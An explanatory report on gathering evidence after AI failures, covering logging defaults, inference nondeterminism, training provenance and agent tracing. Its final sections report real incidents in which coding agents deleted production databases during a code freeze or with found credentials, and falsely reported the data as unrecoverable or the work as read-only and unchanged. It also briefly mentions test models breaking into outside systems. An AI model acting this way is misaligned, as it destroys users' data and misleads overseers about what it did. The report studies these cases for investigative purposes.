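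Kubernetes has no built-in long-term log storage. Its documentation recommends a separate system and describes several ways to send logs to it. The simplest is a collector, a small program on every node that forwards each container's output. The application can also send its own records directly to a database.

### Events and the cluster's audit log

Kubernetes also produces events, which are short notices about things like starting a container, downloading an image or failing to find room for a pod. They would help an investigator work out when the pods restarted and what they downloaded. Kubernetes keeps events for one hour by default, according to its *kube-apiserver* documentation. In the heater case, they would have expired 45 days before anyone looked.

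The audit log would be more useful, but it is off by default. People and programs change a cluster by sending requests to its API server, which can record who sent each request, when, and what it affected. To do this, the server needs a policy file that defines what to record and a location for the log, and neither has a default. Without a policy file, it logs nothing, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. The three big clouds all record configuration changes to their own services by default, so a self-hosted cluster with default settings leaves less evidence of who changed what.

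A policy of a few lines is enough to log every request at the "Metadata" level, which records the user, the time, the type of action and its target. That would show that an employee updated the assistant's deployment on 20 February, but not what the employee changed, because this level omits the contents of the request. The "Request" level includes them, so it would record a new image name or, if the company stored its system prompt in the cluster's settings, the new prompt. Operators have reason to log selectively, because auditing uses extra memory on the API server and some requests contain passwords.

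No audit level would recover the customer's conversation. Chat messages go to vLLM and never pass through the Kubernetes API server.

Some organisations have to turn auditing on. *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set* (STIG Viewer, 2025) reproduces a rule from the US Department of Defense's security guide for Kubernetes. The rule exists partly to provide evidence for investigations. A cluster fails the check if its retention period is missing or shorter than 30 days, though 30 days would again be too short for the heater company's complaint.

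### Why a replay can give a different answer

Even if the heater company had gone beyond the defaults and kept the exact prompt, weights and vLLM version from 1 March, it could send the prompt again and get a different reply.

Random sampling is the most familiar reason an investigator may be unable to reproduce a model's output. It uses numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. vLLM's default seed for the whole server is 0, but the numbers used for each request depend on what the server has processed since it started. A developer can attach a seed to each request, and an investigator who had that seed could generate the same random numbers.

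Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, the result often varies between runs because computers store only a limited number of digits. With three digits, adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The size of the rounding error depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the software picks.

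Thinking Machines argues that the calculations that produce a language model's reply almost never depend on which of an AI chip's parallel processors finishes first. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines therefore rejects, for language models, the explanation many engineers gave for why the order of a sum changes, which was that the processors might finish their shares in a different order each time.

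Thinking Machines traces the variation to batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's reply can depend slightly on how many other people are using the assistant at that moment, although no text passes between the conversations. To repeat the calculation exactly, an investigator would need to know how the server had grouped its work at each step, and vLLM's periodic statistics are far too coarse for that.

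To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in eight. The replies kept diverging after that because each token affects the ones that follow. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

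By these figures, two replies chosen at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time, so a failure to reproduce the exact words is weak evidence that someone has changed the model or invented the transcript. The experiment used one prompt and one model. The first difference between the replies was harmless, since Queens is in New York City, and the experiment does not show how often batching would turn safe advice into dangerous advice.

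The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, vLLM produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with its ordinary kernels. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise it, so the lasting slowdown is probably smaller.

vLLM has since adopted the idea as an option. vLLM extended its support in version 0.11.1, but early results were mixed. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested the first implementation and found that none of the small models they tried gave batch-invariant results, though they did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. In version 0.17.0 vLLM still required an Nvidia H100 or a newer chip. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now covers older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel, and lists more than a dozen model families that its developers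 have checked. The feature remains in beta, and an operator has to switch it on.

The batch-invariance setting has to be on when the incident happens, because an investigator who switches it on afterwards may not get the original reply. Batch-invariant kernels do the arithmetic differently from the ordinary ones. On 15 April they would give the heater company the same reply on every run, but it might not be the reply its customer received on 1 March.

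Thinking Machines notes that the same calculation can also give a different value on another type of chip or with another version of PyTorch, the library that vLLM is built on. A company that has replaced its chips since March may therefore be unable to repeat a run exactly. Faults in the hardware or software beneath the model can do more than change the outcome of a near-tie. In 2025, for example, a compiler error on Google's TPU chips damaged some of Claude's replies.

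For most investigations, it is better to run the prompt many times and count how often the failure recurs. If the assistant recommends tape in 30 of 1,000 runs with the March files and in none with a corrected manual passage, the company has evidence that the original passage contributes to the recommendation, even if no run reproduces the original reply exactly. The company still needs the original prompt and files to run this test.

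### The 45-day complaint on a self-hosted system

With every default in place, the heater company would have very little evidence on 15 April. vLLM never logged the conversation. Any log line showing that a request arrived at 14:02 was deleted with the old pods on 2 April. The Kubernetes events expired within an hour, there was no audit log, and "main" and "latest" both pointed to different versions by then. The company might still find the March commit hash in a download folder, and its own code repository might contain the system prompt. Its application could have saved the chat separately, but none of these three products would have prompted it to.

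Five changes would produce a very different result.

| What to set | Default | Change | Gain on 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Latest commit on "main" | Commit hash for the model and tokenizer, plus a saved copy of the files | The exact model from 1 March |
| vLLM image | Whatever the tag points to | Image digest, plus a saved copy | The exact serving software |
| Text logging | Off | `--enable-log-requests`, `--enable-log-outputs` and `VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL=DEBUG` | The full prompt and the reply |
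| Log storage | About 50 MiB per container, deleted with it | A collector on each node and a store that keeps logs for 90 days | Logs that outlast the pods |
| Audit log | Off | A policy file that records the contents of configuration changes, a log path and 90-day retention | Who changed the deployment in February, and how |

Text logging and log storage together would recover the conversation, including any manual passages that the application had inserted into the prompt. With text logging alone, the text would have disappeared with the pods, and the collector alone would have preserved only 45 days of statistics. A company that would rather not run vLLM at its most detailed log level could have its application write each conversation to a database, which would replace both settings for this purpose. Keeping conversations raises the same privacy concerns here as on the clouds, and the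 company has to restrict access and delete old records itself.

The list omits batch-invariant serving because the company doesn't need it to estimate how often the assistant recommends tape. It would be worth the overhead where investigators need to reproduce one particular run.

Even with all five changes, an outsider would have reason to doubt the records, because the company's administrators control the nodes, the log store and the audit files. Kubernetes can send audit entries to an outside service as it creates them, and a company could do the same with its conversation logs. A copy that the service had held since the day of the incident would be much harder to dispute than a file the company produced after the complaint.

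## MLflow and other records of how a model was made

When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the publisher's records cover only the original version, so the company has to keep its own records of how it made the fine-tuned version.

Suppose the heater company also uses AI to sort warranty claims. It has fine-tuned a small open-weight model on 60,000 past claims, each labelled with the decision an employee made. The fine-tuned model is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to a category, here "valid" or "invalid". A developer retrains it every month on the latest table of claims. If it starts making bad decisions, the company needs to know which code and claims produced the version in use.

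Experiment-tracking software records how a model was made. MLflow, a widely used open-source example, treats each execution of a training script as a run and stores the run's settings, results and output files on a tracking server. It also includes a model registry.

### From a script to a deployed model

A training script that uses MLflow might contain these lines:

```python
with mlflow.start_run():
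    mlflow.log_input(claims, context="training")
    mlflow.log_param("seed", 7)
    model = train(claims, seed=7)
    mlflow.transformers.log_model(
        model, name="classifier",
        registered_model_name="warranty-claims")
```

The first line creates the run. MLflow then records the start and end times, the script's name and a user name. If the developer keeps the script in Git, a version-control system, MLflow also records the current commit. The next two lines record the dataset and the random seed. The last command saves the model and adds it to the registry, for example as version 8 of "warranty-claims", with a link back to the run.

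The model would train equally well without the lines of code that record the dataset and the seed, so a developer who leaves them out gets no error and probably won't notice until someone asks for the record.

A developer can have MLflow record much of this automatically by adding one line, `mlflow.autolog()`. With supported training libraries, MLflow then saves settings, model files and, where applicable, a record of the training dataset. Some commercial platforms don't require that line. Microsoft says its data platform, Fabric, runs the command whenever someone opens a data-science notebook. It also describes a version of MLflow by Databricks, a data-platform company, that captures settings, files and lineage automatically. The same script can therefore leave a much more detailed record on one company's system than on another's.

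To deploy version 8, the developer gives it an alias such as "champion". The claims application always loads the model by that alias, which, like "main" or "latest", can be moved to a different version.

### The code, the seed and the software

The commit identifies the code only if the developer had saved every edit to Git before training, which developers often haven't done. If the developer changed one line to drop short claims, trained the model and then undid the edit, the run would still list the earlier commit, whose script would produce a different model.

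MLflow can save uncommitted edits only through an experimental feature that requires version 3.4 or later and a separate line of code. The feature is meant for applications and agents built on language models, and it does not yet work in Databricks' Git folders. For the claims classifier, uncommitted edits are lost by default.

The seed can determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. MLflow has no general way of finding it. With scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, autologging saves the model's own settings, which include a seed field. But MLflow's example script for autologging never sets a seed, so the field would be empty. The script also splits the data into training and test sets at random without a seed, so a second run would train on different rows.

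When MLflow saves a model, it normally also saves a list of the Python packages needed to run that model, with their versions. This list may leave out packages that only the training script used, and it doesn't cover the chips or their drivers.

### What a dataset fingerprint proves

When a script logs a training dataset, MLflow stores the dataset's name, source address and digest (a short fingerprint), but not the data itself. For most types of data, it also stores a schema, which lists the columns and their types, and a profile, which gives summary figures such as the number of rows.

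In an example from MLflow's documentation, the record of a white wine dataset contains the digest 2a1e42c4, a count of 4,898 rows and a list of columns such as "fixed acidity", but not the rows themselves. To get the data back, an investigator has to download it from the source address, which points to a file on the "master" branch of a public repository. Anyone who can edit that branch can change what she downloads. She could detect the change by comparing the new file's digest with the recorded one, but she couldn't recover the earlier file from its digest.

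For datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, MLflow has a field for the exact revision, but it is empty unless the developer supplies one.

The digest can also stay the same when the data changes, because MLflow calculates it differently for different types of dataset.

| Type of dataset | What MLflow fingerprints | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At most 10,000 rows | New labels in row 10,001 onwards |
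| Spark | The query that produced the data | New rows or labels under the same query |
| Metadata only | Name, source and schema | Any change to the data itself |
| Evaluation set, if large | Rows from the start and end | An edit in the middle |

The first method would ignore 50,000 of the 60,000 claims. The Spark method is the easiest to misread, because two runs with matching digests may have used different data. Spark is software for processing large tables across many machines. MLflow uses a value that Apache Spark's *pyspark.sql.DataFrame.semanticHash* defines as a hash of the query plan, the series of steps that produces the table. According to a comment in MLflow's code, this is more efficient and more consistent than hashing the records. It is a sensible choice for very large tables.

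Digests are also only eight hexadecimal characters long. That allows about 4.3 billion values, enough to tell a company's datasets apart, but few enough that someone could forge a match on an ordinary computer.

MLflow can identify data more precisely if it comes from Delta Lake, a storage format that gives a table a new version number after every change. In Databricks's example dataset name, "my.uc.table@2", the 2 is the version. If the developer doesn't specify a version, MLflow records the latest one at the time of logging, which may not be the one the script read. For example, if the script reads the table at 01:00, a nightly job updates the table at 02:00, and the script logs the dataset at 03:00, the record will name a version that wasn't used to train the model.

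If the developer doesn't specify a table, path or query, MLflow records information about the run as the data's source. An investigator would learn which script loaded the data but would have to read the script to find out where the data came from.

### Who can change the record

The open-source server does not require a login unless the operator starts it with an extra option, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. Without logins, anyone who can reach the server over the network can edit or delete a run, or move the "champion" alias to another model version. The user name on a run is weak evidence of who created it, because MLflow takes the name from the developer's computer and does not verify it.

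Deleting a run only hides it, and someone can restore it until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command. Moving an alias leaves less evidence, because the open-source registry stores only the alias's current target and can't show which version was "champion" on a past date.

Logins improve this, but in MLflow 3.0.1 every user can still read everything by default. Changing a record requires a higher permission level, and deleting one requires a level above that.

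MLflow's access controls have also had security flaws. MLflow creates an administrator account with a password printed in its public documentation, and advises operators to change it immediately. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates this default password a high-severity flaw because it lets remote attackers bypass the login. NVD's *CVE-2025-15381 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw that let any logged-in user read traces and attach assessments to them, even in experiments they had no permission to see. An investigator who finds a reply marked "correct" in an assessment would therefore want to know who could have added it.

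### Weights & Biases, SageMaker and Unity Catalog

Three commercial products record some information that open-source MLflow does not. These products change often, so the comparison below describes how they have generally worked, not a particular release.

Weights & Biases is a hosted experiment tracker. When a run starts inside a Git repository, it saves the commit and a file containing any uncommitted edits. It also saves a list of installed packages. The developer has to log the dataset separately, either by uploading a copy or by storing only an address and checksums. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) note in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that the product streams logged information straight to the cloud, which reduces the load on the customer's machines. For an investigator, this also means the record is on a server the customer doesn't run, although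 the customer's staff can still delete runs.

SageMaker's lineage tracking automatically links the steps of a job that runs on Amazon's platform, from the training data's address through the training job and the model to the endpoint that serves it. The usual way of submitting a script also copies the script's folder to S3, including any uncommitted edits. The training data is less well preserved, because SageMaker records its S3 address, but S3 keeps old versions of a file only if the customer has turned on versioning. Otherwise, if someone overwrites the training file, the recorded address leads only to the new one.

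Unity Catalog is Databricks' system for managing tables, files and models. It automatically records which jobs and queries read or wrote each table, down to individual columns, and shows this lineage for one year. But it generally links a table to a model only if the code includes the same `log_input` line as in open-source MLflow.

| | MLflow, open source | Weights & Biases | SageMaker | Databricks with Unity Catalog |
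|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Git commit | Git commit | Copy of the script folder | Version of the notebook |
| Uncommitted edits | Lost | Saved | Saved in the copy | Saved in the notebook version |
| Training data | Reference, if logged | Copy or reference, if logged | S3 address | Table history; link to the model, if logged |
| Software | Package list with the model | Package list | Container image | Package list with the model |
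| Login by default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retention | Until someone deletes the run | Until someone deletes the run | S3 files follow the customer's rules | One year for table lineage |

None of the four reliably records the seed unless the developer supplies it as a setting, and none keeps a permanent copy of the training data by default. The missing copy matters most when the fault is in the data.

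### When the classifier rejects valid claims

On 15 April a manager at the heater company notices that the classifier has been rejecting valid claims since the start of the month. The company uses open-source MLflow and stores its claims in a Delta table, which the training script reads through Spark. An engineer starts with the rejected claims and works backwards.

The application's log shows that each decision came from "champion". In the registry, "champion" now points to version 8, which the developer created on 1 April. The date fits the start of the trouble, but she can't confirm from the registry that version 8 was in use on any particular day. For that, she has to rely on the application's restart times and the developer's memory.

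Version 8 links to its training run, and version 7 to an earlier run in March. Both runs list the same commit, so the script probably didn't change, though she can't rule out an uncommitted edit.

The two runs also have the same dataset digest, but for Spark this only shows that the query was the same. The data may still have changed and caused the fault. The source field is more useful because it shows that version 7 of the model used version 35 of the table, while version 8 used version 42.

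Delta Lake keeps a history of changes to each table for 30 days by default. The history shows that on 27 March a data-engineering job overwrote the decisions on 9,000 claims. She reads the job's code and finds that it imported decisions from a repair contractor's system, where code 2 means "closed", into the heater company's table, where it means "refused". The job had turned thousands of claims the company had paid into examples of claims to reject.

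The explanation is convincing, but she needs the old decisions to test it. Delta Lake allows a clean-up job to delete replaced data files once they are seven days old, and the company's clean-up ran on 10 April. The history still shows that the update happened, and MLflow still lists version 35, but nobody can read that version of the table. By the end of April the history entry may be gone too.

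Unity Catalog would have led her to the data-engineering job faster, because it records which job wrote to the table and where the data came from. To recover the old decisions, though, the company would have needed a copy of the table from the day of each training run. At 2 KB per claim, 60,000 claims take up 120 MB, which costs about a third of a cent per month to store in S3 at the list price. Protecting the customers' personal details in each copy is a greater burden than storage, as it is with stored conversations.

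If the engineer had a copy of the old table, she could train several models on it and several on the new one, then give all of them the same 200 valid claims. If the models trained on the old table each rejected about 4 claims and those trained on the new one each rejected about 30, she would have strong evidence that the update caused the fault. She would need several models in each group because two models trained on identical data with different seeds can disagree about borderline claims.

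### Provenance that nobody connects to the alarm

The engineer's search was slow partly because nothing linked the rise in rejections to the change in the table. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap in practice. The study held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The participants, mostly data scientists or machine-learning engineers, described real incidents and how they had traced the causes.

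Leest and colleagues use "provenance" to mean records that help explain a fault, such as code versions, configurations and table schemas. They concluded that teams often capture this information by default but don't connect it to the monitoring that alerts them to a problem. One participant in the study said the team tracked versions but had no automatic way to match a configuration change to the sharp shift in the data that followed it.

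This quotation came from the only group that the study rated as advanced in monitoring, so the gap probably isn't limited to beginners. But it is also the only direct evidence the paper quotes for the claim. The study relied on what people said in the sessions and did not check their dashboards, alerts or incident tickets. It shows that some experienced teams have this gap, but not how common it is.

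The incidents resemble the heater company's. Six of the seven groups described data integrity problems, the most common type of failure. In one case, a filter removed a quarter of the data for several months before anyone noticed. Another team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how it imported source data. Only two groups had diagrams of how data moved through their systems, and one of them used its diagram to find a faulty filter quickly. Some teams, like the heater company, depended on colleagues to notice strange outputs.

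If monitoring software had alerted the engineer when the claims classifier's rejection rate jumped, and listed every change to the model, code and data in the previous two weeks, she could have avoided much of her search. The list would have contained version 8 and the table update of 27 March. A change just before a fault isn't necessarily its cause, but it's much easier to start from a short list of candidates than from a registry and several logs.

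### Attempts to record more

Padovani and colleagues built yProv4ML, a Python library that works alongside MLflow and aims to record more lineage than MLflow or Weights & Biases. It uses a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium that describes things (such as a dataset), activities (such as a training run), the people or programs responsible, and the links between them. An investigator could combine records from different tools more easily in this format than in each vendor's own.

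yProv4ML also lets a developer mark each item as an input or an output of the run. Anything the developer doesn't mark counts as an output, so an unmarked training table would appear in the record as something the run had produced. The library can't yet repeat an experiment from its record alone, though its developers want it to. They also plan to save the commands a developer types while setting up a project, which would help where someone had cleaned a dataset by hand.

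Padovani and colleagues think developers neglect provenance because it takes extra work, produces a lot of data and has few immediate benefits. Xu and colleagues similarly found that people mostly change server settings when they can see the effect.

When keeping records has no immediate benefit, a company can make it compulsory. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vague requirement that people should be able to interpret a model with specific ones that a reviewer can check. For example, the development process must save the training data, the test data and every preprocessing step (a change to the data before training, such as removing incomplete rows).

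They tested the idea on two small models. The first was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They followed the saved steps in Excel and got the same line as the original code. The second was a classifier that predicts whether someone has a high income. They could not reproduce its behaviour this way, so they instead used saved examples of how changing a person's details would change the prediction. The tests show that the requirements are workable, but they show little about how useful the requirements would be after an incident, because neither test involved a language model or a real failure.

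Vonderhaar and colleagues found that yProv4ML had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so they had to save them as model parameters. They concluded that no available tool tracks all the necessary provenance correctly. This conclusion seems too strong, because Data Version Control, which they list, can record the command, inputs and outputs of each step in a pipeline, although the developer must define those steps first.

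The heater company could immediately require a reviewer to open the saved copy of a version's training table before that version becomes "champion". This rule would have preserved the old decisions, and a reviewer who compared the copy with the previous month's might have noticed 9,000 changed labels before any customer lost a claim.

### Which training examples caused the behaviour

With complete lineage, the company would know which 60,000 claims it had used to train version 8, but not which of them led the model to reject a particular customer's claim.

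The direct way to test whether a training example affected a decision is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes. If training takes ten minutes, testing all 60,000 examples one at a time would take about 417 days on one machine. The results could also be misleading. If thousands of wrong labels affected the model in the same way, removing any one of them would probably not change the decision, so the test would miss their combined effect.

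Testing groups of examples is more practical. The engineer could retrain without the 9,000 changed claims and see whether the rejections stopped, even if she had no copy of the old decisions. But she could choose that group only because the table's history had made her suspicious of it. The result would also be weaker evidence than a comparison with the old table, because removing the claims removes their descriptions as well as their wrong labels.

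Faster methods, such as influence functions, avoid retraining by estimating how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly less. These estimates can be unreliable for large neural networks. Tracing an output to particular training examples is much harder for a general-purpose language model, whose training data can run to trillions of tokens. Even a developer with all of that data may have to search it for likely causes, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

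## The Replit database deletion and the tracing of AI agents

To find out what an agent did after a company connected it to a live system, an investigator needs a record of the agent's actions. Training records can't show this. In the Replit database deletion, the best-known agent failure of 2025, most of the public's information came from the agent's own messages, and some of it was false.

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and runs software from written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to SaaStr, the app used one database for both testing and live data, so a mistake during development could destroy real records.

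### Nine days with Replit's agent

On 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, and then found that it had deleted his database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission.

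When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze, it said that it had. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every earlier version. But on 19 July he reported that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to a saved checkpoint, had worked.

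Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem.

Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases that same weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a production database and reads its data through a read-only copy. The agent can still restructure the development database. When the user publishes an update, Replit flags any structural changes that could remove data, asks for approval, and then applies the changes to the production database.

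### What the agent reported and what others could confirm

Lemkin published screenshots of his chat with the agent. Neither he nor Replit appears to have published a database log or a full transcript of the commands, so outsiders can check only some of the agent's statements.

| The agent's statement | What other evidence shows | A record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Masad confirmed it | The command and its result |
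| Nobody could restore the data | False: the rollback worked | The list of saved checkpoints |
| It deleted 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | SaaStr repeats the figures | Row counts in the restored database |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had used the agent for nine days, though the contacts may be older | File history and the dates on the records |
| It panicked after seeing empty query results | Nothing public | The transcript, for the empty results only |

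Some press reports treated the chat as a log. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" had confirmed that the deletion was irreversible. A log is a record that software makes automatically as each command runs. Lemkin had an answer that the agent generated after the deletion, and it incorrectly said that the data could not be recovered.

It is less clear why the agent gave that answer. SaaStr describes it as an attempt to conceal the deletion. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. The Stack reports that Replit's public guide did describe a rollback that covered database changes. Ignorance would be enough to explain the false answer, but Masad had an obvious interest in that explanation, and the screenshots can't rule out either one.

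The human accounts also conflict over who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did so manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. A record of who started the restore would show which account is correct.

According to the guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback discarded the AI conversation along with later changes to the code and database. A customer who rolled back to recover the data could therefore lose the best account of how it disappeared, unless Replit held another copy. Lemkin's screenshots had already preserved part of the conversation.

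### Why a confession is weak evidence

A language model answers questions about its own past as it answers any other question, using whatever is in its context window. If the window still contains the commands and their results, the answer may well be accurate. Replit's agent, for example, was right that it had deleted the data.

An agent's answer about its motives rests on much less evidence, because the context window holds the text of earlier steps but not the computation that selected one command over another. People often say "I panicked" to explain a rash act, so a model could easily produce the phrase whether or not anything inside it resembled panic. Lemkin also mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze in his question, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept a premise like that even when part of it is wrong.

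An investigator can still use the confession as a list of things to check. If the agent mentions empty query results, she can look for a query that returned nothing shortly before the deletion. She would need experiments to test whether the empty result caused the deletion, such as resampling, which Anthropic used to test its models' stated reasoning in a 2026 review.

### A deletion with better records

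In 2026, Wisp, a company that sells publishing software, found its production database empty after a user logged in and received a brand-new account. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, describes how its engineers used independent records to trace the loss to a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

They began with the database's catalogue, the internal tables in which the database system PostgreSQL keeps information about everything it stores. The catalogue listed the tables as new and not yet analysed, and its counters showed almost no deleted rows. Something had therefore removed and recreated whole tables. Prisma, a database tool, records its past changes in a table of its own, and that table was missing. A group of tables that Prisma did not manage still held months of data, which pointed to a Prisma command.

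Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer. The engineers searched nearly 2,000 of these files for dangerous Prisma commands and found one that matched what had happened. The agent had compared the database with its planned design, a task for which Prisma needs a "shadow" database as scratch space. It had given the live database's address both as the database to compare and as the shadow database. Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without prompting the user, as Prisma confirms.

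Just before the command, the agent wrote that its checks would be read-only. Just afterward, it reported that the production database was healthy and that it had changed nothing. The command is timestamped 14:32:39 in the transcript, and the first new user account appeared in the empty database 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51.

This transcript contained three kinds of evidence of differing weight. The agent's statements that it was only reading were self-reports, and the second was false. The tool call recorded the exact command that the agent's software received. A tool result records the command's output, which may show nothing alarming even when the command erases a database as a side effect. The database catalogue and the new account came from outside the agent's software, so they could confirm the wipe.

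Wisp concludes that the agent believed the command was safe. The transcript is consistent with an honest mistake, but a record of what the agent wrote can't establish what it believed. Wisp also calls the transcript immutable, although it was an ordinary file that anyone with access to the computer could have edited. Tampering is unlikely here because the transcript matches the database. Wisp wrote the account itself, on a blog that promotes its products, but the fault has recurred. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes another Claude agent making the same mistake with a developer's live database later that month.

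Most of this evidence survived by luck. Claude Code has by default deleted transcripts after 30 days, so a company that noticed a problem after 45 days would normally find the file gone. PostgreSQL's standard settings don't log successful commands. Wisp's engineers had to infer the deletion from the state of the tables, which was possible only because nobody had yet restored a backup over them. File history, such as the commits in a Git repository, could have helped Lemkin by showing which code files had changed during the freeze.

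### One trace, step by step

Tracing software collects this kind of evidence deliberately. It divides a task into spans, each of which records one step's start time, duration and some details. Every span in the task carries the same trace ID, plus the ID of the span that started it, so software can reassemble the steps into a tree.

Suppose the heater company has an agent that tidies its repair-ticket database. An employee asks it to remove test tickets. The agent deletes every ticket opened before a certain date, including real ones, and then reports that it has removed 12 test tickets. A trace that follows the most widely used conventions would look roughly like this:

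| Span | Start | Duration | Normally recorded | Recorded only on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | 14:02:10.0 | 7.0 s | Agent's name | The employee's request |
| First model call | 14:02:10.1 | 3.1 s | Model, token counts | Full prompt and reply |
| Tool call, `run_sql` | 14:02:13.3 | 0.6 s | Tool's name, call ID | The command and its result |
| Database command | 14:02:13.4 | 0.4 s | `DELETE FROM tickets WHERE opened < ?` | The date behind the question mark |
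| Second model call | 14:02:14.0 | 2.9 s | Model, token counts | The claim about 12 test tickets |

The database span is the most useful one here because it shows that the agent selected tickets by date, although the employee had asked for test tickets. It does not show the date itself, because tracing software commonly masks the values in a command to protect personal data.

That span exists only if the program behind `run_sql` also has tracing software and receives the trace ID. Coding agents often run commands in a terminal instead, and a program started that way may not produce spans. In Wisp's case, a trace without text would probably have shown that the agent used its terminal tool at 14:32:39, but not which command it ran. Even a complete database span normally comes from the program that sent the command, not from the database server, so an investigator would still compare it with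 the data.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The conventions in this example come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for traces. It standardises field names so that an investigator can search records from different products in the same way. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents, tools and searches of document stores.

The text of prompts and replies is not recorded by default. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's conventions stated that software "SHOULD NOT" capture user input or model output by default, partly because long prompts could slow the application down. Current practice is similar. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that a developer can use one import and one line of code to add tracing to a program that calls OpenAI's models, but must enable content capture separately. The event for the full chat history is also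 opt-in, and according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI applications, some programming languages don't support it yet.

So a company can install tracing and see a diagram of every request without recording the text of the conversation. The default is sensible for privacy, but like Bedrock's CloudTrail entries, such a trace shows an investigator only the time and size of a conversation.

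The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development", so names and structures can change. Software written for version 1.36.0 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format unless the operator asks for the new one. Two applications in the same company may therefore store the same information under different names, and a search for one name would miss records stored under the other. OpenTelemetry notes beside each field that the conventions have since moved to a separate repository.

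### Products that keep the text

Developers also use tracing products made specifically for AI applications. These generally do record content, because they are mainly for debugging and it is hard to debug a prompt without reading it. LangSmith comes from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and Langfuse is an open-source alternative. MLflow has added tracing to its experiment records, and OpenAI's kit for building agents, the Agents SDK, also includes tracing.

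The table gives long-standing defaults. A particular release or price plan may differ.

| Product | Text of prompts, replies and tool calls | Retention | Share of runs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Saved | 14 days; 400 days for traces with feedback | All |
| Langfuse | Saved | Until deletion on the company's own server; shorter access on cheaper cloud plans | All |
| MLflow Tracing, open source | Saved | Until someone deletes the trace | All |
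| OpenAI Agents SDK | Saved | Depends on the service that receives the traces | All |

These settings take effect only after a developer connects an application to LangSmith, Langfuse or MLflow. The Agents SDK traces every run by default and sends the records to OpenAI, except for organisations with zero-retention contracts, which cannot use the tracing service. All four tools let developers hide the text in their records, and a company that handles medical or financial questions may well have done so.

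The heater assistant recommended tape to the customer on 1 March, so LangSmith's base retention period would have ended on 15 March, a month before the complaint. LangSmith keeps a trace longer when someone attaches feedback to it. If the customer had clicked a thumbs-down button and the company's application had passed that on, the whole exchange would still have been available on 15 April. Langfuse or MLflow on the company's own server would have kept it with or without feedback.

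### When an agent uses a person's credentials

The systems an agent acts on may not identify it, even when a trace does. Software uses credentials to get access, such as a password or an access token (a long secret code), and an agent usually uses credentials that belong to a person or a company. In Wisp's case, a developer had left a file with the database owner's credentials in the folder where Claude Code was working. PostgreSQL would have treated a command from the agent as if it came from the owner.

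PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a similar problem in April 2026. A coding agent in Cursor, a code editor, was working on a test system when it found an access token and used it to delete the company's live storage volume at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. In this case there is evidence beyond the agent's confession, because Railway's Abdelwahab reproduces the deletion request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data.

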